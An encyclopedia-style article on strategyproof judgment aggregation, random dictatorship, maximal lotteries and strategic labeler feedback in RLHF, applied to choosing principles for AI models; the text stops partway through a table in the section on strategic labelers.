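# Mechanisms for eliciting truthful judgments despite strategic incentives

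## Why votes on AI principles reward misreporting

Mechanisms for eliciting truthful judgments are procedures that give people a reason to report what they actually think. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists study them for elections, juries, expert panels and surveys, and the same questions arise when a group decides how an artificial intelligence (AI) system should behave. Some language models learn how to behave partly from a written list of principles. In constitutional AI, for example, a model uses such a list to criticise and revise its own answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats choosing the list as a problem of combining people's judgments about principles, and leaves open "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers?"

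A vote is one way to choose principles for AI. But participants can often get a result they prefer by reporting judgments they do not hold, and a list of principles built from such reports misrepresents what the voters believe. Researchers have proposed remedies including voting rules that use chance, payments that reward honest answers even when nobody knows the right one, and discussion before the vote.

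### A vote among three people

Suppose three people have to settle how an AI assistant should handle questions about a legal but dangerous activity, say climbing without a rope. They vote yes or no on three propositions:

- (a) Adults may judge their own risks.
- (b) Information about the activity is safe to give to anyone.
- (c) The assistant should answer questions about the activity without a warning.

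All three people agree that (c) holds exactly when (a) and (b) both hold. Beyond that they disagree:

| | (a) | (b) | (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Person 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's row is their judgment set, meaning their answers to all the propositions on the list. A report is truthful if it matches the person's sincere judgments, whether or not they are correct.

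The group's judgments in the table contradict each other, even though each person's are consistent. The group accepts that adults may judge their own risks and that the information is safe. Everyone thinks these two claims imply that the model should answer without a warning, but the group rejects that conclusion. A developer who copied the bottom row into a model's constitution would be giving the model contradictory instructions.

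An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns everyone's judgment sets into one collective result, and judgment aggregation is the study of such rules. The simplest rule is a majority vote on each proposition separately, but the table shows that it can produce an inconsistent result. Dietrich and List (2007) illustrate this well-known pattern in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* with a university committee that votes on whether a candidate teaches well, does good research, and deserves tenure.

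A popular fix is premise-based voting, in which the group votes only on the premises, (a) and (b), and derives the conclusion, (c), from the results. In the table, (a) and (b) both pass, so (c) passes too and the contradiction is gone. This method always gives the group a consistent set of answers.

Person 2 thinks the assistant should give a warning, but if person 2 votes honestly, the assistant will give none. If person 2 instead votes no on (a), despite believing it, then (a) fails by two votes to one and (c) fails as a result. This is manipulation, which means reporting a judgment one does not hold to get a result one prefers. Person 3 can do the same by voting no on (b). If both do it, the group goes on record as rejecting two principles that a majority of its members accept. That false record matters more for an AI constitution than for a tenure committee. Proposition (a) is a broad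 principle, and a model that learned to reject it might apply that rejection to questions about diets, medicines or motorcycles that nobody had in mind when voting.

### What the voter wants from the vote

Dietrich and List separate the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so. A voter has an opportunity when some false report would change the group's verdict on some proposition to match the voter's own. This depends only on the rule and how the others vote. Whether the voter has an incentive to use the opportunity depends on what they care about.

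An outcome-oriented voter cares only about the conclusion, and a reason-oriented voter cares only about the premises. If person 2 is outcome-oriented, they benefit from lying about (a), because the lie changes the group's verdict on (c) to the one they want. A reason-oriented person 2 would gain nothing from the lie. The group already agrees with them on (a), and lying would reverse that verdict without changing the one on (b), where their honest no is outvoted.

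Dietrich and List prove that this holds in general. Premise-based voting is strategyproof when everyone is reason-oriented, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, but it is not strategyproof when people are outcome-oriented. Which case applies depends on the voters, not on the voting rule. Dietrich and List note that advocates of deliberative democracy tend to expect voters to care about reasons, while economists often expect them to care about outcomes. For an AI consultation, the economists' guess seems at least as plausible, since members of the public who use the assistant will see whether it gives warnings but may never see the principle behind them.

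Many people will care about both the premises and the conclusion. Terzopoulou and Endriss (2019), in *Strategyproof judgment aggregation under partial information*, study voters who give every proposition equal weight and want the group to disagree with them on as few as possible. If person 2 votes honestly, the group disagrees with them on two propositions, (b) and (c). Lying about (a) gains them nothing, because the group then disagrees with them on (a) and (b). Terzopoulou and Endriss show that no such voter ever gains from lying under premise-based voting when the conclusion requires all the premises. But if the weights change slightly, so that the conclusion comes first and the premises only break ties, a well-informed voter can again gain from lying.

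If the group voted only on (c), nobody could gain by lying about it, but the group would then have a policy on warnings and no view on (a) or (b), which is awkward if the purpose was to write down principles. Surprisingly, the 2007 paper also shows that if all voters are outcome-oriented and play their best strategies, premise-based voting and a direct vote on the conclusion give the same verdict on the conclusion. Here, persons 2 and 3 vote no on everything, person 1 votes yes on everything, and (c) fails by two to one, as it would in a direct vote. Premise-based voting adds only a set of collective "reasons", which in this case are false.

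All of this, like the theorems below, assumes that people want the group to share their judgments. Dietrich and List point out that someone can believe a claim without wanting the group to endorse it. Their example is an oil company owner who believes that carbon emissions warm the planet but would prefer an official panel to deny it, because a tax depends on the panel's finding. A seller of climbing equipment could be in the same position on (b). No ordinary voting rule makes such a person honest. The seller would misreport even if the rule adopted the seller's report as the group's decision.

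### Why averages invite exaggeration and medians do not

Consultations can also ask for numbers, such as a rating of how cautious an assistant should be. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) extends the theory to numerical answers, and its definition of manipulation covers yes/no votes as a special case.

Write Jᵢ(x) for person i's sincere answer on issue x and J(x) for the group's answer when person i reports sincerely. Write J′(x) for the group's answer when person i reports something else while all other reports stay the same. Person i can manipulate the rule on issue x if J(x) differs from Jᵢ(x) and some false report has one of these effects:

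- J′(x) < J(x), where Jᵢ(x) < J(x)
- J′(x) > J(x), where Jᵢ(x) > J(x)

A person has an opportunity to manipulate the result on issue x if the group's answer on x differs from their own and a lie would move it towards theirs. The lie may be about x or about another issue. A rule is non-manipulable if nobody has such an opportunity on any issue, whatever combination of judgments people report.

Suppose three people rate from 0 to 10 how freely the assistant should discuss the activity, and their sincere answers are 2, 5 and 8. The average is 5. The person at 8 finds that too low, reports 10 instead, and pushes the average up to about 5.7. If the person at 2 responds by reporting 0, the average returns to 5 and two of the three reports are false. (People whose ratings help to train AI models can exaggerate in the same way.)

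The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and here it is also 5. If the person at 8 reports 10, or any other number above 5, the median doesn't change. If they report a number below 5, the median moves further from 8. The same is true in reverse for the person at 2, and the person at 5 already has what they want. Nobody can get a better result by misreporting, because the median depends on which side of it a report falls, not on how far away the report is.

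A majority vote is also a median. If no counts as 0 and yes as 1, and the number of voters is odd, the median is the majority's choice. Medians can therefore have the problem shown in the table, even when people give numerical estimates instead of yes or no. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. Each expert's total equals the product of their other two figures. The median figures are 106 thousand euros per worker, 26 million workers and a total of 2,900 billion euros, but the first two multiply to 2,756 billion.

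### The two theorems

The median works well on one issue and can be incoherent across several for the same reason. By Dietrich and List's Theorem 2, any non-manipulable rule that accepts every combination of consistent individual reports must satisfy two conditions. Issuewise independence means that the group's answer on an issue depends only on what people report about that issue. Reinforcement monotonicity means that the group's answers do not change if one more person switches to them.

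Independence is needed because, if reports about (a) affect the verdict on (c), someone who cares about (c) may benefit from misreporting (a), as person 2 does under premise-based voting. Averages fail the other condition. If half a group answers 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15. If one person then changes their answer from 10 to 15, the average rises, even though that person has moved to what was the group's average.

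Theorem 3 concerns groups that face three or more interconnected issues, in the sense that some answers to three or more of them clash only when taken all together. Yes to (a), yes to (b) and no to (c) is such a clash, since any two of those answers could stand without the third. For problems of this kind, no non-manipulable rule satisfies all four of the following conditions:

- *Universality*: the rule accepts every combination of consistent individual judgment sets.
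- *Collective rationality*: the group's own answers are complete and consistent.
- *Anonymity*: the result does not depend on who submitted which report.
- *Pairwise neutrality*: when the group splits between two judgment sets, the rule favours neither. If a certain set of people can carry the first against the rest, the same people could carry the second against the rest.

The three-person vote shows why. Suppose some rule met every condition. By Theorem 2, it decides each proposition using only the votes on that proposition, and by anonymity, only the number of yes votes matters. The judgment sets "yes, no, no" and "no, no, no" differ only on (a), so neutrality between them means that (a) needs as many votes to pass as to fail, which is two of the three. The same goes for (b). In the table, (a) and (b) therefore both pass, so (c) must also pass for the result to be consistent. Since (c)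 has only one yes vote there, one yes vote must always be enough for it. Now suppose persons 2 and 3 instead reject all three propositions. Then (a) and (b) fail by two votes to one, but (c) still passes on person 1's vote, so the group's judgments are inconsistent.

Theorem 3 belongs to a family of results that began with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1975. Their theorem covers elections where voters rank candidates. If at least three candidates can win, voters may hold any ranking, and the rule always names one winner, then the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

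Dietrich and List proved a close counterpart for judgments in 2007: when chains of implication connect all the propositions on a list, only a dictatorship is non-manipulable, complete and consistent while allowing every proposition to pass or fail. The three-person example meets this condition if the group also votes on whether (c) follows from (a) and (b). It does not if that link is fixed, as it is here, which Terzopoulou and Endriss observe about lists of this form. The 2007 theorem then does not rule out accepting a proposition only if everybody accepts it and otherwise rejecting it. This rule is consistent, strategyproof and not a dictatorship. Theorem 3 rules it out only by requiring neutrality, which the rule violates because one person can override everyone else to reject a proposition but not to accept one.

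### Which condition could go

So something has to give, and the options differ a good deal in how much they would cost a public vote on AI principles.

Giving up neutrality leads to rules like the one just described. A presumption of caution has some merit when the propositions are permissions. But with a thousand participants, almost no proposition would pass if everybody had to agree, and a participant who preferred permissive principles could fairly complain that the organisers had decided the matter in advance.

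Giving up completeness looks more promising. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies quota rules, which accept a proposition, or its denial, once enough people support it. These rules are always strategyproof. If every proposition has the same quota, consistency is guaranteed only when the quota exceeds n − n/z, where n is the number of voters and z is the size of the largest set of propositions that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. In the example z is three, so the quota must exceed two-thirds of the voters, and a group of 300 would need 201 votes to accept or reject any proposition.

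This quota can leave the group with no position on some questions. Suppose 210 of the 300 accept (a), 210 accept (b), and 120 accept both. The group adopts the two premises but has no position on (c), because neither the 120 who favour it nor the 180 who oppose it reach the quota. In the original three-person vote, "more than two-thirds" means all three people, so the group decides nothing. Longer chains of reasoning require an even higher quota. Gaps may be tolerable in a constitution for an AI model, but the model or its developer then fills them in ways nobody voted on.

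Universality could be dropped if opinions followed a simple pattern. Majority voting never produces a contradiction when the voters can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The three people in the example cannot be lined up this way. Only person 1 accepts (c), so person 1 must stand at one end. Then (a) requires person 2 to stand next to person 1, and (b) requires person 3 to do the same, but a person at the end has only one neighbour. Some theorists hope that discussion brings opinions into this pattern, but an organiser cannot count on it.

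Few people would give up anonymity outright by accepting one named participant as dictator. Random dictatorship instead draws the dictator by lot, giving everyone the same chance. The theorem doesn't apply to this rule because it covers only rules without randomness.

The remaining option is to give up some non-manipulability, as premise-based voting does. People can't manipulate the verdicts on the premises, but they can manipulate the verdicts derived from them. Premise-based voting works best where everybody agrees which propositions are the premises. With AI principles that may be unclear, because some people will reason from (a) to a view about warnings, while others will start from a firm view about warnings and look for a general principle that fits it.

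Whoever chooses the order then has power over the result. If the group first rejects (c) and then accepts (a), it must reject (b) to stay consistent, even though two of the three people believe (b). Dietrich and List show that, under mild conditions, voting in sequence is strategyproof only when the order doesn't affect the result. So if organisers can change the result by choosing the order, voters can usually manipulate it too by misreporting their judgments.

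Another response is that the standard is too strict. Under the 2007 definition, a rule is strategyproof only if nobody who prefers group judgments closer to their own can gain by misreporting, including someone who cares about only one proposition. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) calls this much stronger than the usual condition for rankings, which assumes that each voter wants the group's ranking to differ from their own on as few pairs as possible. The objection is fair, but weakening the standard seems to be of limited help. The same paper reports earlier proofs that the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters, meets the weaker condition for up to three options but fails it for four or more.

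Botan and Endriss (2020), in *Majority-Strategyproofness in Judgment Aggregation*, weaken strategyproofness in another way, by requiring protection against manipulation only when issue-by-issue majorities are consistent, either on the honest reports or on the reports a manipulator is trying to produce. Several well-known rules meet this requirement, including the judgment version of the Kemeny rule.

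Letting participants state how probable they think each proposition is, instead of answering yes or no, does not prevent manipulation. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) shows that, apart from trivial cases, every non-dictatorial rule for combining such probabilities can be manipulated if it respects unanimous agreement. According to *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021), a strategyproof rule also cannot guarantee the best possible result for the participant who fares worst, or keep the gaps between participants as small as possible. An organiser who wanted to protect minorities in these ways would have to accept some manipulation.

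### Honest for whatever reason, and right or wrong

Strategyproofness is a strong requirement because honesty must be a best choice for each person whatever the others do. A truthful equilibrium requires less, since honesty need only be a best choice when the others are honest too.

The gap appears if we keep premise-based voting but replace person 3 with a second person who accepts all three propositions. Proposition (a) now has three honest yes votes and (b) has two. Person 2 still wants to block (c), but a false no on (a) would leave it with two votes, enough to pass. Honest voting is therefore an equilibrium for this group. But if the newcomer voted no on (a), person 2's vote on (a) would become decisive, and lying would again block (c). Person 2's reason to be honest therefore depends on how they expect the others to vote. Payments for honest reports usually aim for this kind of equilibrium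 and usually have the same weakness, because people who expect others to answer dishonestly or carelessly may lose their reason to be honest.

Neither property makes anyone's judgment correct. Proposition (b) is at least partly a factual claim about what happens when people get this information. If all three people had read the same mistaken article about the activity, they could report sincerely and all be wrong. Dietrich and List treat accuracy as a separate problem from manipulation. They prove that a larger group's median is more likely to be right if people judge independently and each person is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and also more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. When they allow for misleading circumstances that affect everyone, larger groups still do better on issues where people tend to be competent, but the chance of error no longer approaches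 zero.

It is not obvious that (a) has a correct answer. Theorems about accuracy assume that one exists. A strategyproof rule does not, which is an advantage in a vote on values but also means that the rule offers no protection against sincere mistakes.

### Would people actually do it?

Dietrich and List say that whether people take an opportunity to manipulate will depend largely on how well they know the judgments of others, and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. Person 2's lie works because the vote on (a) is close and person 2 knows it. In a consultation with thousands of participants, hardly anybody knows how the count stands, and a single vote almost never decides the result.

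Terzopoulou and Endriss turned the point about information into a model. Their voters are cautious and lie only if, given what they know, the lie might improve the result and cannot make it worse. Under these assumptions, ignorance can remove the incentive to lie. The plurality rule adopts whichever complete judgment set the most people submit. Well-informed voters can manipulate it, but in a group of seven or more, people who know nothing about each other's views cannot do so safely. In premise-based voting, someone who puts the conclusion first but still cares a little about the premises has no safe lie if they don't know how the others will vote on just two of the premises. This is because if (b) is going to fail anyway, a false no on (a) may defeat a principle they believe in and gain them nothing.

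The same paper shows that keeping votes secret doesn't deter a voter who cares only about blocking (c). This voter needs no information, because voting no on every premise can never help (c) pass and might stop it. Secrecy therefore restrains people with mixed motives but not single-minded voters, who are presumably the ones an organiser worries about most. The model also makes the rules look somewhat better than they are, because it assumes that voters are cautious. It leaves out the incentive of a participant who thinks a lie will probably help and is willing to take the risk.

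Manipulation may also be hard to work out, which would offer another defence. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) shows that finding a successful manipulation of premise-based voting on complicated lists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. But this result concerns the hardest cases, and with three propositions, person 2 can find the lie in a few seconds.

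Organised groups are a further worry, because a campaign can tell its members how to vote and has a fair idea of its own numbers. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) considers coalitions that attempt only the manipulations they can recognise from the results still open to them. In elections with three or more candidates, under rules that use only each voter's first choice, the only rules that resist these coalitions are those that no group could manipulate in any case. Votes on connected principles are a different problem, so the result carries over only by analogy, but it gives organisers little reason to rely on coalitions being short-sighted.

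Many people may prefer to tell the truth, and Terzopoulou and Endriss assume that they do so whenever lying would gain them nothing. In a large vote, lying about (b) usually gains a participant nothing, because one answer will almost certainly not change the result. But for the same reason, participants also have little reason to find out whether (b) is true.

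## Letting one randomly drawn participant decide

Random dictatorship gives every participant a reason to report honestly, whatever the others do. The organisers collect everyone's judgment set, draw one participant at random, and adopt that person's report as the group's decision. Everyone is equally likely to be drawn, regardless of what anyone reports. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes the version for elections, in which all the ballots go into a hat and the candidate ranked first on the one drawn wins.

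### Why nobody gains by misreporting

Take a participant i in a group of n people and hold everyone else's report fixed. The draw picks somebody else with probability (n − 1)/n, and then i's report makes no difference. It picks i with probability 1/n, and then the group adopts i's report whole. Write Rⱼ for the judgment set that participant j reports, and uᵢ(R) for the value to i of the group adopting the set R. On average, the draw is worth this much to i:

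(1/n) × uᵢ(Rᵢ) + (1/n) × (the sum of uᵢ(Rⱼ) over everyone else)

Only the first term depends on what i reports. If i wants the group to share i's judgments, that term is largest when i reports their sincere judgment set. This holds whether or not the others are honest, so random dictatorship is strategyproof.

In the vote about climbing without a rope, person 2 could block (c) under premise-based voting by falsely rejecting (a). Under random dictatorship, the same lie changes nothing if the draw picks person 1 or person 3. If it picks person 2, an honest report would already block (c), so the lie would only add a false rejection of (a).

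But if person 2 cares only about (c), the lie does not hurt them either. The reports on (a) are therefore reliable only if people care at least slightly about the premises, or prefer to tell the truth when lying would gain them nothing.

### One draw for the whole list

The result is always consistent because it is one participant's own judgment set. In the three-person example, the group adopts "yes, yes, yes", "yes, no, no" or "no, yes, no", each with probability 1/3. Proposition (c) passes with probability 1/3, while (a) and (b) each pass with probability 2/3.

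Random dictatorship also treats people and judgment sets equally, in the sense that each set's chance of being chosen is the share of participants who reported it. Dietrich and List's impossibility theorem does not apply, because it assumes that the reports alone determine the result, whereas here the same three reports can lead to three different results. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, also assumes that chance plays no role.

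This equality holds only before the draw. Afterwards, only one person's judgments count. Brandt (2017), in *Rolling the Dice*, calculates the loss for a group that splits two to one, as this one does on (c). A majority vote gives two-thirds of the group the verdict they want. Under random dictatorship, persons 2 and 3 get the verdict they want with probability 2/3 and person 1 with probability 1/3, which averages 5/9. The advantage is that people in the minority have some chance of getting their way.

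It might seem fairer to draw a new participant for each proposition, so that nobody decides everything. The chances of passing would still be 2/3 for (a), 2/3 for (b) and 1/3 for (c). But the three draws would now be independent, and the group could end up with a combination of answers that nobody gave. There are two ways to reach a contradiction:

- (a) and (b) both pass but (c) fails, with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 8/27.
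- (c) passes although (a) or (b) fails, with probability 1/3 × (1 − 4/9) = 5/27.

The group's judgments are therefore inconsistent with probability 13/27, or almost half the time.

The draw must adopt one person's whole report to secure both consistency and honesty. Drawing separately for (a) and (b) and deriving (c) from the results would remove the contradictions, but it would give person 2 a reason to lie again. With honest reports, (c) would pass with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If person 2 falsely rejected (a), only person 1 would accept it, and (c) would pass with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9.

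Some participants will have no view on some propositions. Random serial dictatorship deals with this by drawing an order of participants instead of a single person. The first person's answers stand, the second fills any gaps as far as consistency allows, and so on. This is still strategyproof, but the group may face one lottery over results when another would suit some people better and nobody worse. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship to people with ties in their preferences can avoid such lotteries and stay strategyproof.

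### What other lotteries could do

Gibbard's 1977 paper asks which rules that use chance are strategyproof. In its model, voters rank the options, and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise the expected value of the result by submitting a false ranking, whatever values they attach to the options, as long as those values fit their true ranking. Gibbard proved that every such rule is a lottery over rules of two simple kinds:

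- *Unilateral* rules, under which only one voter's ballot has any influence.
- *Duple* rules, under which only two options can win, whatever the ballots say.

Random dictatorship is a lottery over unilateral rules. A majority vote between two randomly drawn options is a lottery over duple rules. A voter who misreports their order of those two options can only help the one they like less. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015) compares the two kinds of lottery in particular cases and finds that lotteries over dictators work best for choosing an option that many people rank first, while votes between random pairs work best for avoiding options that many people rank last.

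Requiring efficiency narrows the choice further. A rule is efficient if it never chooses an option when there is another that everybody prefers. If there are at least three options, duple rules fail this test, because everybody may prefer a third option to both members of the pair. A unilateral rule passes only if it is a dictatorship. Suppose voter k controls the result and prefers x to y. If everybody else also prefers x to y, an efficient rule cannot choose y. The other ballots have no influence, so y cannot win whatever the others prefer. The same holds for every option except k's favourite, so k is a dictator. An efficient, strategyproof rule is therefore a lottery over dictators, and if it treats voters equally, each is equally likely to be drawn.

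Later work has found few ways round this. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, showed that any rule that limits the role of chance and respects unanimity is either dictatorial or open to manipulation. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) allows the lottery to select several options together, but again finds that only random dictatorship remains.

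We can apply Gibbard's theorem to AI principles by treating each consistent judgment set as one option, which gives four options in the climbing example. But the theorem assumes that voters could rank the options in any order, and this might not be true of people voting on principles. Someone who accepts all three propositions, and wants the group's answers to be as close as possible to their own, would never rank "no, no, no" above "yes, no, no". If all voters judge outcomes this way, other rules can be strategyproof too, including the rule that accepts a proposition only when everybody does. When people may care about how the principles work in combination, as seems likely for a constitution, random dictatorship is the only fair choice left.

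Gibbard took the theorem as bad news and called all such lotteries "grossly defective" as ways for a community to decide. Brandt is more positive, because giving every participant an equal chance of being drawn is much fairer than having a fixed dictator.

### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries use chance only when majorities conflict, whereas random dictatorship uses it even when a large majority agrees. Let M(x, y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery that gives each option x the probability p(x) is maximal if, for every option y, the sum of p(x) × M(x, y) over all x is at least zero. In other words, for any option y, at least as many voters on average prefer the option drawn from the lottery to y as prefer y to it.

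If one option beats every other by a majority, it is called the Condorcet winner, and the maximal lottery selects it for certain. Brandt notes that most political elections seem to have one. Sometimes there is none, as when five people rank three draft constitutions like this:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 1 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by three votes to two, Y beats Z by four to one, and Z beats X by three to two. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 3/5 and Y and Z with probability 1/5 each. Its average margin against Y is 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × (−3) = 0, and its average margins against X and Z are also zero.

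Now suppose that one of the voters who prefer Y, then Z, then X reports Z, then Y, then X instead. Every majority is then three to two, and each draft gets a probability of 1/3. By ranking Y lower, the voter has raised the chance of their favourite, Y, from 1/5 to 1/3 and lowered the chance of their least favourite, X, from 3/5 to 1/3. In a three-way cycle, each draft's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, so narrowing Y's win over Z lowers X's chance.

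Gibbard's theorem implies that some voter can sometimes manipulate maximal lotteries, because these lotteries are efficient and are not random dictatorships. Weakening the definition of strategyproofness helps little. In *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) consider voters who prefer one lottery to another if it is more likely to give them the better result. They prove that, with four or more options, such voters can manipulate every rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

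People can also influence a maximal lottery by adding options. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), two of three voters prefer one option to another, so the less popular option has no chance. Adding a third option creates a cycle, which gives the less popular option a 1/3 chance of winning. Under random dictatorship, a new option can only take probability away from the existing ones. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses maximal lotteries to compare AI models, shows that a small shift in the participating population can also change the lottery a lot, even if no majority changes sides.

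The case for maximal lotteries rests on other advantages. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove that, under some technical conditions, only maximal lotteries handle both merged groups and near-copies well. If two groups would each choose the same lottery, the merged group can choose it too. If several options are near-copies, they share the probability that one of them would have had alone, in the proportions that a vote among the copies would give. Random dictatorship handles merged groups well, but when it divides probability between copies, it ignores how people with a different favourite rank them, which is a real drawback when rival drafts differ by a phrase.

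In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose using maximal lotteries to train language models. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between responses. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that RLHF behaves much like the Borda rule, which scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others.

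In the *Jackpot!* experiments, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on 2,048 simulated choices between colours. Three-fifths of the simulated people preferred blue, then red, then green, and the rest preferred red, then green, then blue. For every five people, red scores seven Borda points and blue six, and the model trained with RLHF almost always answered red. A model trained to approximate a maximal lottery almost always answered blue, the majority's first choice. When the preferences formed a cycle, the maximal-lottery model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues do not claim that their method is strategyproof, and the experiments could not test this because the simulated people always reported their true preferences.

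### The lost compromise

Suppose ten people each favour a different list of principles. Each values their own list at 1 and the other nine at 0. An eleventh list, a compromise, is worth 0.9 to everybody. Under random dictatorship, each person gets their own list with probability 1/10 and otherwise gets a list they value at 0, so average welfare is 0.1, compared with 0.9 under the compromise.

Random dictatorship is still efficient in the sense used above, because each of the ten lists is somebody's favourite. But all ten people would rather have the compromise for certain than take part in the draw. They would get it if everybody reported it as their favourite, but each person could then do slightly better by reporting their own list, which gives them 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 instead of 0.9. Because this incentive leads everyone to report honestly, each person ends up with an expected value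 of only 0.1.

Gibbard proved that, with three or more options, a strategyproof rule can avoid this kind of loss only if it is an ordinary dictatorship, in which the same person always decides. Any other strategyproof rule sometimes chooses a lottery when everybody would prefer another one. The proof uses a similar case. The draw picks voter k with probability α, k's favourite is x, and everybody else's favourite is z. If people value their favourite at 1 and the other side's at 0, the draw is worth α to k and 1 − α to each of the others. Everyone then prefers a compromise worth more than α to k and more than 1 − α to the rest.

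A vote between two randomly drawn lists does a little better. The compromise is in the pair with probability 2/11, and it then wins by nine votes to one. Average welfare is 2/11 × 0.9 + 9/11 × 0.1, or about 0.25. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (2022) shows that, with m options, no strategyproof rule can guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen with probability above 2/m. The compromise reaches that limit here. But a list everybody dislikes can win if it is drawn with another bad one. The maximal lottery would choose the compromise with certainty, and in this example no single person could gain by lying.

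Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. But when they applied a version built into a trained model to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, the loss was limited.

### Attempts to win the compromise back

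One natural fix is to draw a small panel and let it vote. If three of the ten people are drawn and compare the lists in pairs, the compromise beats each member's favourite by two votes to one. If each member instead votes honestly for a single list, the result is a three-way tie, and the group must draw lots again. The improvement therefore depends on the voting rule, which also gives members an opportunity to manipulate the result.

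Suppose that thousands of people hold the three judgment sets from the climbing example in equal numbers, and that a panel of three uses premise-based voting. One panel member shares person 2's views and wants (c) to fail. If this member votes honestly, (c) passes when both colleagues accept (b) and at least one accepts (a), which happens with probability 1/3. If the member falsely rejects (a), (c) passes only when both colleagues accept (a) and (b), which happens with probability 1/9. The lie therefore changes the verdict on (c) with probability 2/9. In a vote among thousands, one lie would almost never change the verdict, so manipulation is more rewarding for members of a small panel.

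Another approach is to propose the compromise first and hold the draw only if somebody rejects it. In the ten-person example, everybody would accept. But if people can see each other's lists before they decide, they can also use their own lists as threats. Suppose one participant values the compromise at only 0.12 and a neighbour's list at 0.5. The draw is worth (1 + 0.5)/10 = 0.15 to this participant, so they reject the compromise. If the neighbour falsely names a list that the participant values at 0, the draw is worth 0.1 and the participant accepts. The neighbour then gets 0.9 instead of about 0.1. Large consultations also have a simpler problem, since a single objector is enough to bring back the draw.

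Organisers who fear an extreme result might exclude any list reported by fewer than 5 per cent of participants. People who expect their sincere list to fall short would then have a reason to report a more popular one, as supporters of small parties do in ordinary elections. The threshold would not reduce the chance that an organised bloc above it decides the result, which without the threshold equals the bloc's share of the participants.

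The draw elicits honest reports only while participants believe that nothing else affects the result. If staff use the draw only to collect the reports and then write a compromise based on all of them, participants who come to expect this will again gain by exaggerating, as they do when reports are averaged.

Using the draw only some of the time has a similar problem. Suppose the original three people use random dictatorship with probability q and premise-based voting otherwise, and person 2 cares twice as much about (c) as about (a). If (a) is worth one unit to person 2, falsely rejecting it under premise-based voting wins (c) but loses (a), for a net gain of one unit. Under the draw, the same lie loses one unit, but only if person 2 is drawn. Honesty is therefore at least as good for person 2 as lying only if q/3 is at least 1 − q, so the draw must be used at least three-quarters of the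 time. With n people and a vote that person 2 knows to be decisive, the required probability is at least n/(n + 1), which is about 99 per cent for a hundred people.

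## Strategic feedback in the training of AI models

People can also shape a model by comparing its answers, which gives them similar reasons to misreport. In RLHF, a developer shows people, called labelers, a prompt with two responses and asks which is better. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model that scores any response, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

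The usual way of fitting the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that labelers choose partly at random, and less so when one response is much better. If a labeler values response A at r(A) and response B at r(B), then

P(labeler picks A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A labeler who values A 0.5 more than B picks A 62 per cent of the time, and one who values it 3 more picks it 95 per cent of the time. The developer can therefore infer how strongly labelers prefer A from how often they choose it. But this also lets labelers exaggerate. If the first labeler picks A every time, they will seem to care far more than they do.

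### How one labeler can spoil the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study k labelers who each compare n pairs of responses chosen by the developer. Every response has measurable features, such as how much detail it gives. Each labeler gives each feature a weight and values a response at the weighted sum of its features. An honest labeler chooses according to their own weights, with Bradley–Terry randomness, while a strategic labeler chooses as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can expect to get a model that is better for them by using false weights.

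Two existing methods fail this test even with unlimited data. Both fit a separate reward function to each labeler. Pessimistic Social Welfare then looks for the model with the highest total reward, and MaxMin-RLHF for the one that is best for the worst-off labeler. In one of the paper's examples, the model can give either of two responses. Call their features detail and warnings:

| | Detail | Warnings |
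|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Response B | 3/4 | 0 |

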